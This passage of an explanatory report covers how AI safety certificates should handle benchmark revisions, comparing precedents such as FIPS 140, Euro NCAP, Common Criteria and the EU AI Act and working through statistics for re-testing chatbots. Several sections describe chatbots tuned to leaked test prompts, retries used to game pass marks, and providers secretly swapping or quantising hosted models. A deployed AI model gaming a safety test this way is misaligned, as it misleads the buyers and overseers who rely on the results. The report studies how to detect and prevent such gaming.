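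NIST is less clear about what buyers may do with a historical module. On its transition page, NIST supports buying and using such modules for existing systems. But in the notice that accompanies historical certificates, it advises agencies not to include these modules in new procurements and lets each agency decide whether to keep using them based on its assessment of the risk. An agency that wants to buy 50 more units of a device it already uses could cite NIST guidance for or against the purchase.

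#### When another scheme relies on the list

A change of status can also affect certificates from other issuers. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems, and its guidelines require a cryptographic module with a "current" FIPS 140 validation. Nobody had defined "current" until June 2026, three months before the move, when EAC (2026) ruled that only modules on the active list qualify and that a module must be on that list when the EAC certifies the voting system.

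That ruling would have penalised manufacturers that had chosen an active module years earlier and were still developing or testing their systems. The EAC therefore let them apply for an exception if the module had been active when development began. It decides these requests case by case. EAC's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) requires every system submitted for testing from 1 January 2027 to have a module on the active list, and it prohibits revoked modules.

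AI certificates could easily cause the same problem. A hospital's contract might require a chatbot with a "current" safety certificate, and when a new benchmark version came out, the hospital and its vendor would argue about what the hospital had bought. The scheme should define "current" before anyone puts it in a contract.

The EAC has a clearer rule for voting systems that reach the end of their life, for example because the manufacturer no longer supports them. It rescinds the certification and removes the system from its active list. But the EAC describes this as "not punitive" (EAC, 2026), and it does not invalidate the earlier certification. The records remain public, so a county can still show that it used a certified system in a past election.

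#### Holders who could not finish in time

A queue formed despite the long transition. In July 2026, two months before the deadline, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reported that 614 modules had finished FIPS 140-3 validation, 285 were under review and another 234 were in laboratory testing. If the 614 are comparable with the 771 certificates on NIST's active list in November, about 35 modules were finishing each month, and July's queue would take about 15 months to clear.

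FedRAMP gave cloud providers three options and said it could not and would not help them choose. They could switch to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep their historical module until its replacement was approved, or use the replacement before its approval. Providers that chose either of the last two had to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

This policy kept services running, but it left providers with a risk caused partly by slow approval. The option of using an unapproved replacement also points to a general weakness of certification. If a developer's new model is safer than its certified one, a strict certificate requirement keeps customers on the less safe model until the testing body has time to test the new one.

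Some companies have to wait for two other parties. Hurst describes customers who buy a finished product with a cryptographic module inside and can't replace the module themselves. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, and a module that included them received its certificate about 19 months later. Product makers then had to build the certified module into their products and test it. A company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model is in the same position. If the model fails version 2, the company may have to wait for that developer to release a better model before it can book its own test.

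#### Different dates for different changes

NIST sometimes moves certificates to historical status without waiting for a new standard. Many modules became historical on 1 July 2022 because of new requirements for exchanging encryption keys. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) traces the change to an announcement in 2017 and requirements published in April 2018, so vendors had more than four years to prepare.

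NIST's table of such changes gives separate dates for new submissions and existing certificates. For one old method of creating digital signatures, the last submission date was 31 August 2020, and existing certificates became historical the next day. For a method of exchanging keys, NIST stopped accepting submissions at the end of 2020 but set no date for moving existing certificates. An AI scheme could also set the two dates separately, ending existing certificates soon after a leak of test prompts but setting no end date for them after a small addition to the test.

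The historical list is the part of this system most worth copying, because it preserves the evidence without presenting it as current. The time limits are far too long for AI. A module validated in November 2026 can stay active until November 2031, whereas Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index went from version 4.1 to version 5.0 in less than five months. A historical list also suits cryptographic modules better than chatbots, because an old module with a fixed version number can keep doing the same job for years, while a chatbot's historical certificate may describe a system that no longer exists.

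### Euro NCAP: a year beside the stars

When Euro NCAP changes its tests, a car tested in an earlier year keeps its stars for that year. The maker doesn't have to replace the old rating, so there is no transition deadline. Buyers have to find out how the tests have changed since.

The Fiat Punto shows how much the year of a rating can matter. It earned five stars for adult occupant protection in 2005. Fiat was still selling the car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars. By then the crash tests were harder, and Euro NCAP combined its results for adults, children, pedestrians and driver-assistance technology into one overall rating. The Punto had almost none of that technology. Both ratings were correct, but a buyer in 2016 who knew only about the five stars would have greatly overestimated how safe the Punto was compared with newer cars.

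The stars also still help buyers because the tests have become harder. MLCommons notes that five-star cars rose from almost none to more than 86% of sales in one large market. If the tests had not changed, a share that high would be a sign of saturation.

Of the four schemes, Euro NCAP is the most similar to a public AI benchmark, because it tests a product, publishes a grade and expects the test to get harder. An AI scheme could easily adopt its dated ratings by printing the year and version next to the grade. But Euro NCAP announces its plans years ahead and has recently made major changes about every three years, to match the time it takes to design a car. An AI benchmark may change more than once in a year, so the year alone might not identify the test. A Euro NCAP rating also applies to a car model with fixed equipment, and the car can need a new rating if the maker changes that equipment.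 A chatbot can change overnight without looking different to its users.

Buyers also can't tell from a certificate's date that its result was wrong. If 200 of the prompts behind a 2026 certificate had leaked, the date would still show only that the certificate was fairly recent.

### Common Criteria: an old product against new attacks

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and the chips in bank cards. Its certification schemes distinguish between a change to the product and a change in the threats it faces.

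A developer that changes a certified product reports the effects of the change to the certifier. If the change is minor, the certifier can extend the certificate to the new product version without a full evaluation, a process called maintenance. After a major change, the laboratory must evaluate the product again, but it can reuse earlier work.

Reassessment applies to an unchanged product. The laboratory searches again for weaknesses using the attacks known today, some of which may not have existed at the first evaluation. If the product resists these attacks, the certifier can confirm its resistance as of a new date. Otherwise, the certificate no longer reflects how secure the product is, even though the original evaluators may have made no mistakes.

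A maintenance report shows only that the developer's changes did not undermine the original result. It does not show whether the product resists newer attacks, so a buyer could mistake a report from this year for evidence of a recent security test.

There is no common deadline by which all holders must have their products reassessed. Certificates generally stay on the public list of certified products for five years, then move to an archive unless the certifier has extended them. If a holder does nothing, its product may therefore remain on the list for years after becoming vulnerable.

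AI safety benchmarks need something like reassessment because attackers keep finding new ways around a chatbot's safeguards. The certification scheme would keep the certified chatbot fixed, run the new attacks on it and publish the dated result. Separating changes in the chatbot from changes in the threat would also help a buyer see why a certificate had lost its value.

The methods transfer less well. Security evaluators can often trace which functions a software change affects, but one new sentence in a system prompt can alter a chatbot's answers on unrelated subjects, so a developer's report is weak evidence that a change is minor. A typical security evaluation also takes months, and attacks on chatbots, such as PRISM Eval's automatically refined prompts, develop much faster than that. An AI scheme could not commission a laboratory study for every new attack. It would have to collect new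 attacks into regular updates, with a faster procedure for the most dangerous ones.

### What AILuminate requires

AILuminate has a stricter rule for old results than any of the four schemes. Ghosh and colleagues require anyone who publishes a result from a deprecated version to declare prominently that it is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making." Companies may still produce new results on a deprecated version for internal development. Researchers may publish such results if they also report results from the newest benchmark.

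The rule contains no transition period. If a certificate depended on an AILuminate grade, its holder would have to describe the grade as useless for decisions on the day MLCommons deprecated that version, perhaps before any testing body could offer the new version. For a buyer, this would have nearly the same effect as immediate withdrawal of the certificate.

The MLCommons FAQ is less strict and gives scores no expiry date. The two positions are compatible if a score remains valid until MLCommons deprecates the release. But MLCommons does not say in either document whether a new release automatically deprecates the previous one.

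Whether old grades stay current will matter once MLCommons starts to replace worn-out prompts continuously. According to the MLCommons FAQ, each release will incorporate and note any changes to the prompts. If every release made the previous one obsolete, replacing a handful of prompts would make every published grade obsolete. But if old releases stayed current, companies could choose the one on which they had done best, and the rules against comparing versions would make this hard for buyers to notice.

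The obsolescence rule also applies equally to every change, whether the old prompts had leaked or had only become too easy. A bad result can remain useful for longer than a good one, because a chatbot that gave violating answers to 5% of an easy set of prompts would probably do badly on a harder set too. The developer should not be able to dismiss the old result as officially obsolete.

Companies may also overlook the rule. The MLCommons guidelines on advertising a grade don't mention the obsolescence declaration. In their model sentence, a chatbot has achieved "Very Good" on v1.0, with a retrieval date in December 2024. A company that copied this sentence after v1.0 was deprecated would follow the guidelines' specific instructions but leave buyers unaware that the version was out of use. The retrieval date doesn't show that the version is obsolete or whether the grade has since changed.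 Ghosh and colleagues say that published results may receive live updates when problems arise.

MLCommons already suggests that organisations refer to AILuminate benchmarks and risk labels when they assess suppliers, but it has announced no rule for what happens to a label when its benchmark changes. It could set one before it issues the first Risk Label. A public register that listed each label as current, historical or revoked, with a reason and a date, would give buyers better information than the word "obsolete" alone.

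### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a grandfathering rule, but it concerns legal duties rather than benchmark scores. Under Article 111, a system that was on the market before a cutoff date has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cutoff was originally 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed both the requirements and the cutoff to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

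Some older systems get a deadline under the EU AI Act instead of an open-ended exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, also apply to older systems.

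Like the old rule for FIPS 140-1, Article 111 spares companies the cost of bringing existing products up to new requirements. It also gives them a reason to launch before the cutoff date and to describe later changes as insignificant. The people affected by a system, such as job applicants, bear the risk and usually cannot find out when it went on the market.

Article 111 does not cover changes to a benchmark. A chatbot may be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements because its design hasn't changed, even though the benchmark behind its private certificate has changed twice. The certification scheme would still have to decide what to do with the certificate, and the holder could not use Article 111 to insist on keeping it. A scheme could borrow the idea that a significant change ends the exemption, but it would need to define "significant" more exactly. MLCommons's rule for changes to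 a tested system is more exact, but also much stricter.

### A default for each kind of change

No AI scheme has yet published a full set of rules for old certificates. The proposal in the following table combines parts of the four precedents. It assumes that the scheme adopts a new version once a year and issues certificates that are valid for up to two years.

| Change | Proposed default for existing certificates | Reason |
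|---|---|---|
| Error fix | Re-grade the saved answers. A certificate stands if the corrected result passes. Other holders have three months to pass a new test. | The old result was wrong, but re-grading shows for whom it matters |
| Harder items | Certificates stand until they expire, for at most 12 months, under the old version's name. | The old result is still true |
| Contaminated items | Mark certificates as under review. Holders have three months to pass a test on fresh items. | The old result may be too good, and nobody can tell for which systems |
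| New hazard | Certificates stand for the hazards they name. Holders take the new part at renewal, within 12 months. | The system passed everything it was tested on |
| Higher pass mark | End old certificates on one date, 12 months after the announcement. Holders whose old result clearly meets the new mark need no new test. | The old result is accurate but no longer good enough for some holders |

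In every case, the scheme would close the old version to new applicants on the day the new one opened. When a certificate ended, the scheme would move it to a public historical list showing its version, its dates and the reason it ended. With yearly versions and a 12-month limit, no more than two versions would have valid certificates at the same time.

The scheme should shorten these periods if the possible harm is severe. Twelve months is reasonable for a harder set of defamation prompts, but too long if the new prompts get certified chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. When a release contains several changes, the scheme can apply the rules to each part of the test separately. If fraud prompts leaked and the publisher also added a hazard, certificate holders would have three months to retake the fraud section and could wait until renewal to be tested on the new hazard.

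The table omits immediate withdrawal because a fault in the test rarely justifies it. Immediate withdrawal makes sense if the evidence concerns the certified system itself, for example if re-grading reveals that the chatbot gave usable instructions for a weapon, or if the holder deliberately trained it on leaked prompts. The scheme should then list the certificate as revoked, so that buyers do not confuse it with one that is only out of date.

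The scheme needs to check whether the testing bodies can meet a deadline before announcing it. Three months would be too short for 60 full tests at ten a month, but it might be enough if each chatbot only had to answer 200 replacement prompts. A holder that books a test by a published date but has to wait should keep its certificate until it gets a result, for perhaps three more months at most. This resembles the EAC's temporary relief for voting systems, except that holders would know the conditions in advance and would not have to request an exception.

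Who pays for a new test should depend on who caused the problem. Under this proposal, the scheme would pay for re-grading and new tests after its own or the publisher's errors, and could do so from a common fund raised by a small addition to every certification fee. Holders would pay when the test became harder or the pass mark rose, because they would have to expect such changes when they applied. It is harder to decide who should pay after a leak, since most holders will have done nothing wrong and the scheme may never find out who was responsible. Paying for new tests after a leak from the common fund would at least remove one reason for innocent holders to fight them and one reason for the scheme to keep quiet about the leak.

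## Re-testing a certified system or showing that it still qualifies

Once a scheme has set its deadlines for moving to a new benchmark version, each certificate holder has to show that its chatbot qualifies under that version. No AI scheme has published a procedure for this, but a workable procedure would have three steps. First, the testing body confirms that the chatbot is still the system it tested. It then decides which old results it can keep, which saved answers it must re-grade and which items the chatbot must answer again. Finally, it compares the result with the new pass mark, which in this section's examples is a violation rate of 2% on version 2.

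### Confirming that it is the same system

If the holder runs the model on its own computers, the check is fairly simple. The testing body compares hashes of the model's weights, system prompt and filters with those it recorded on the day of the test. Many companies rent a model from a provider instead and can't see these files. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises testers to record the provider as well as the model version. Two providers may serve the same model with different limits on conversation length or different degrees of quantisation (rounding the model's numbers to save memory).

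A change of provider can also remove a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Azure service may block a request before it reaches the model. A company that moves a model from Azure to its own servers loses that filter, so its chatbot is different even though the model is the same.

Hosted models also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that queries hosted models every hour and compares the probabilities behind their answers in each set of 24 samples with those in the next. The method detected 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) and seven providers. All but three were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes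 changes regularly. A certification scheme would have to compare new samples with samples saved on the day of the test, because a gradual change may not show from one day to the next.

A testing body with its own copy of an open-weight model can check whether a provider is serving that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a statistical test for this and tries it on a provider that secretly replaces Gemma 2 9b with a version rounded to four bits. Gemma 2 9b has a published AILuminate grade, but that grade is weak evidence of the rounded version's safety.

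Honest providers also differ in their settings and equipment, and a good test has to ignore those differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for them and then counts the answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. A few hundred requests, costing only cents, were enough to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of its answers.

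Frequent checks need a strict threshold. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. At 0.1% per check, the chance falls to 5%.

An alarm is also only evidence of a change, which may or may not affect safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model's parameters are the same as before, and lists fine-tuning, quantisation and a new system prompt among the changes a deployed model can undergo. Quantisation might not change the violation rate, while one new sentence in the system prompt might double it. The testing body should therefore rerun the old benchmark version after an alarm. A few verdicts will differ even if the system hasn't changed, because a model's answers can vary at a temperature of zero, for example with how the provider groups requests.

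Under MLCommons's strict definition, a changed chatbot is a new system and would need the full test. The rest of the procedure applies to a chatbot that has passed this first check.

### Sorting the old results

Suppose version 2 has 12,000 items, of which 9,000 are unchanged from version 1, 1,000 have corrected scoring rules and 2,000 are new. If the judge is the same, the testing body can reuse 9,000 verdicts, re-grade 1,000 saved answers and send the chatbot only the 2,000 new prompts. If the three groups contain 90, 15 and 60 violations, the chatbot's violation rate on version 2 is 165 ÷ 12,000, or about 1.4%. With a new judge, the testing body would have to re-grade all 10,000 saved answers.

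Re-grading requires good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the prompt templates, settings and exact version of the test code. Its guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes tests of safeguards, but a safety test needs the same records. MLCommons keeps chatbots' answers to AILuminate and uses them for purposes such as checking its judge, so it could re-grade them for a new version.

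Keeping old verdicts slightly favours the holder, because the scheme only has old verdicts from chatbots that passed. Among chatbots with a true violation rate of 1.2% on version 1, exactly at that version's pass mark, about half pass, and those average roughly 134 violations in 12,000 answers instead of the expected 144. Carrying over their verdicts preserves this lucky advantage, which is less than 0.1 percentage points but could last through many versions. The scheme should therefore require a complete new run from time to time, perhaps at every second renewal.

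### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A holder that has edited its chatbot can't show that it still qualifies merely by finding no significant difference between the new result and the old one. Suppose the old violation rate was 1%, and the edited chatbot gives 6 violating answers to 300 of the old prompts, a rate of 2%. A chatbot still at 1% would do at least this badly about 8% of the time, so the increase isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the edit may have quadrupled the violation rate.

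The argument also rewards careless testing. With 50 prompts instead of 300, the holder would be even less likely to find a significant difference.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the holder. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. For a fixed pass mark p₀, the test starts from the assumption that the chatbot's true rate p is too high:

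H₀: p ≥ p₀, against H₁: p < p₀.

The chatbot passes only if the result would be unlikely under H₀. In practice, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its violation rate has to be below the mark. This is the strictest of the three rules for systems near the mark, and a holder needs enough items to have a fair chance of meeting it. If p₁ is the chatbot's true rate, the required number is approximately

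n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)².

Here z_α is 1.645, which limits the chance of passing a chatbot exactly at the mark to 5%. The value of z_β is 0.842, which gives the holder an 80% chance of passing (the test's power). For a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% and a mark of 2%,

n = [1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.122]² ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,400.

With 4,400 items, the chatbot passes if it has at most 72 violations, a rate of 1.64%. With 80 violations, a rate of 1.8%, it would fail, because a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would have 80 or fewer about one time in five.

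The closer a chatbot is to the mark, the more items it needs.

| True violation rate | Items needed to show a rate below 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 990 |
| 1.25% | 1,900 |
| 1.5% | 4,400 |
| 1.8% | 29,300 |

These figures apply to independent prompts. If prompts come in families of ten with the modest correlation from Kaur's illustration, the required number rises from 4,400 to about 8,400. A holder that expects a rate of 1.8% would do better to improve its chatbot than to look for a test with 29,300 prompts.

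The testing body should fix the number of items in advance. If it checked the result after every 500 answers and stopped at the first passing result, a chatbot at the pass mark would pass more than 5% of the time.

#### Comparing an edited chatbot with the certified one

A scheme may not want a full re-test after every small edit. It could instead ask the holder to show that the new build's violation rate is at most a margin δ above that of the certified build. The assumption to disprove is then

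H₀: p_new − p_old ≥ δ.

Both builds should answer the same prompts. Suppose that out of 12,000 prompts, 96 produce violations from both builds, 24 from only the certified build, and 30 from only the new build. The new build then has 126 violations and the certified build has 120, a difference of 0.05 percentage points. The standard error depends only on the prompts where the builds differ and is about √54 ÷ 12,000, or 0.06 points. The upper limit for the difference is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.15 points. This is below a margin of 0.2 points, so the new build passes. If each build had answered a separate set of 12,000 prompts with the same violation counts, the upper limit would have been about 0.26 points and the new build would have failed.

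Small edits to a chatbot can add up, just as small corrections to a benchmark can. Five edits that each add 0.2 percentage points to a chatbot's failure rate would raise it from 1% to 2%. The scheme therefore has to compare each new build with the last build that took the full test, and it should also check that the new build's failure rate stays below the pass mark.

### Limits on retries

A chatbot exactly at the mark has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If its developer can take five independent tests, each with fresh items, the chance of passing at least once is

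1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

The problem is much worse if the scheme accepts any measured rate at or below the mark. The same chatbot would then pass about half the time, and five tries would give it a 97% chance of passing at least once.

Banning retries would be unfair to good systems, because a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% has a one-in-five chance of failing the 4,400-item test. A scheme can allow more tries and still limit the total risk to 5% by making each try stricter. The table shows how many items each try then needs to keep 80% power.

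| Tries allowed | Chance of passing a chatbot at the mark, per try | Items per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4,400 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5,700 |
| 5 | 1% | 7,300 |

Two tries seem a reasonable compromise. They give the 1.5% chatbot a 96% chance of passing and need about 11,400 hidden items, slightly fewer than AILuminate has in one language. Five tries without repeated items would need about 37,000.

The scheme also has to define what counts as a try. If every new build started with a clean record, a developer could change one word of the system prompt and get a new set of tries. If ten nearly identical builds at the mark each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The scheme should count tries per product, include every test that has started, and publish the total next to the result. A developer that has retrained its model after a failure could get a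 new allowance, but only after explaining what it changed.

In its FAQ, MLCommons sets no limit on how often a company may take the Official Test. It says that final results "can be published" afterwards, which leaves open whether a company could keep bad results private.

#### What each try reveals

Every test sends hidden prompts to a computer that the developer or its provider controls. MLCommons warns that prompts recorded during online testing may end up in later training data. Drawing a random sample of the hidden set for each test only slows the exposure. If each test uses 4,400 of 12,000 hidden prompts, a developer that takes five tests will have received about 90% of them.

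Practice tests reduce the number of official tries. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run the offline practice test as often as they like. MLCommons also has a public demo test, but gives two different sources for its 1,200 prompts. According to the technical guide, they are a 10% random sample of the official test, while according to the FAQ, they come from the practice test. The FAQ is probably right, because the guide lists the official prompts as confidential, and publishing a sample would reveal a tenth of them.

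A testing body could avoid sending prompts to the developer by running the model on its own computers. NIST opened a programme of this kind in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes volunteer testing on unseen data in a closed environment, meant to reduce the risk of test data ending up in training data. The programme's first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover chatbot safety tests. Many commercial chatbots also depend on outside services that a developer can't easily move into such an environment. For those chatbots, the scheme has to rely on a contract that forbids the developer to store or study the prompts.

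### Partial re-tests

If the publisher changes only the fraud prompts, a re-test limited to fraud saves the holder up to eleven-twelfths of the work. The MLCommons FAQ rules this out for official AILuminate results. Every Official Test must include all the prompts, because MLCommons calibrates its scoring to the whole set. A certification scheme with a fixed mark for each hazard would have less reason to forbid partial re-tests, as long as the chatbot is unchanged.

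Re-tests limited to the changed hazard can mislead when a developer has modified the chatbot to pass. A company that fails the new fraud prompts may instruct its chatbot to be more helpful to people who claim to be fraud victims, which may also make it more willing to reveal private information. A re-test of fraud alone would miss the privacy problem. Repeating the full test is the safest response. A smaller option is to re-test fraud and add a random sample of prompts from the other hazards. A sample of about 800 would give the testing body an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 2% across those hazards, though it would probably miss a rise confined to one of them.

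Partial re-tests are also unreliable if a company can keep its passes and repeat only its failures. A chatbot with a 50% chance of passing each of 12 hazards would have only about a 0.1% chance of passing all 12 in a single test, even if it took the complete test four times. If it could retake just the failed hazards, it would have a 46% chance of passing all 12 within four rounds. A company should therefore retake a hazard only because the publisher changed it, and a failure in an unchanged hazard should lead to a full test.

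The boundaries between hazards are not always clear either. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose answer contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. AILuminate counts any violation under the prompt's hazard. If a publisher tightened its definition of fraud, some saved answers to defamation prompts might also become violations, and re-grading only the answers to fraud prompts would miss them.

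### Comparison with a model that has already passed

A company may want to skip most of a test because its new system closely resembles one that has passed. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains such a shortcut. Developers of the most advanced models can use the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control and cyberattacks. For each risk separately, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

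The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

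The new model has three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, all its scores are at or below those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
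- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise have to give the AI Office for its most capable models. The developer still has to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report.

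*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. A developer that releases all three at once could show that Opus, the largest, is safe and rely on that result for a smaller model with similar safeguards.

This makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that knows less biology can usually give less help, but it doesn't work for an ordinary chatbot certificate. The benchmarks in the code's second condition measure what a model can do, while AILuminate measures how often its answers break the rules. A smaller model may be worse at recognising disguised requests and so break the rules more often.

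Some of the code's conditions are also weak. A model can serve as a reference because it was on the market before the chapter appeared, even if it never went through the full assessment. The code gives no figures for a "negligible" error or a "wide" margin, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. Developers judge the comparison themselves, so they can avoid the outside evaluation that might have exposed a mistake. However, the AI Office receives the justification and can ask questions.

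A certification scheme could still borrow the structure. A company could have a new chatbot compared with one that had fully passed the current version of the benchmark. The testing body would run both systems on the same prompts and compare their violation rates hazard by hazard, using the non-inferiority test. A chatbot that passed this way could not serve as the reference for another.

The code requires a developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds, such as a material improvement in evaluation methods, to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The developer does not have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Under this approach, a new benchmark version would require a new assessment only if it cast serious doubt on the old conclusion. This is less predictable for certificate holders than a fixed deadline, but it avoids re-testing systems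 for trivial changes.

### When the normal procedure does not work

A provider may retire a model while some customers keep using it, for instance under an old contract. MLCommons requires a system to be reachable online for the Official Test, so the testing body would need access to a customer's copy, with the certified system prompt and filters. If no customer agrees, the scheme could convert the old score using a bridge study. Suppose rates of unsafe responses typically double on version 2. An old rate of 1% then corresponds to between 1.6% and 2.5%, so the model may or may not meet a 2% limit. An old rate of 0.5% corresponds to roughly 0.7% to 1.4%, so the model would probably pass. The scheme could extend that certificate briefly if it labelled the score as an estimate, since an individual model may do much worse on new prompts than the conversion predicts.

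If a provider updates a hosted model without notice, the certificate holder may have done nothing wrong, but its customers still have an untested chatbot. Suppose a monthly check finds no change on 1 May and a clear change on 1 June. The checks support the certificate up to 1 May, but nobody knows when in May it stopped being valid for the product. The scheme should suspend the certificate and test the updated chatbot, rather than revoke the certificate, because the original result was correct. Holders can protect themselves by asking their provider for a fixed, dated model version and advance notice of any change, and a scheme could require a contract with these terms for certification.

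A testing body that lacks the answers but kept its verdict on each item can still remove withdrawn items and recalculate the rate, though it can't re-grade anything. Even a total score is enough for some small corrections. If a chatbot had 120 violations in 12,000 answers and the publisher withdraws 200 items, the worst case is that all 120 violations were on the remaining items. The rate would then be 120 ÷ 11,800, or 1.02%, which still meets version 1's mark of 1.2%. If the publisher instead corrects the scoring of 50 items, the worst case is 170 violations, or 1.4%, which is above the mark, so the chatbot has to answer those 50 items again. The scheme should not count this as a retry if the testing body lost the answers.

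The hardest case is a system tuned to the old items. Ghosh and colleagues discourage any technique that improves test results without improving safety to the same degree, such as training a chatbot to refuse the topics in the hazard categories, and warn that it may lead to exclusion from the benchmark. Poor results on version 2 don't prove such tuning, because the new prompts may be harder. To check for it, the testing body should write fresh prompts to the old specification and compare the results. If a chatbot had 60 violations on 12,000 old prompts (0.5%) and has 15 on 1,000 fresh ones (1.5%), a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

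The fresh prompts must be as difficult as the old ones, which the testing body can check by running both sets on systems that predate the benchmark. If those systems do equally well on both sets but the tested chatbot does worse on the fresh one, the chatbot has probably learned the old prompts. It may have done so through an accidental leak, so accusing the developer of cheating would require further evidence. In either case, the testing body should discard all the chatbot's old results, including those on unchanged items, and rerun the whole test with prompts that the developer has never received.
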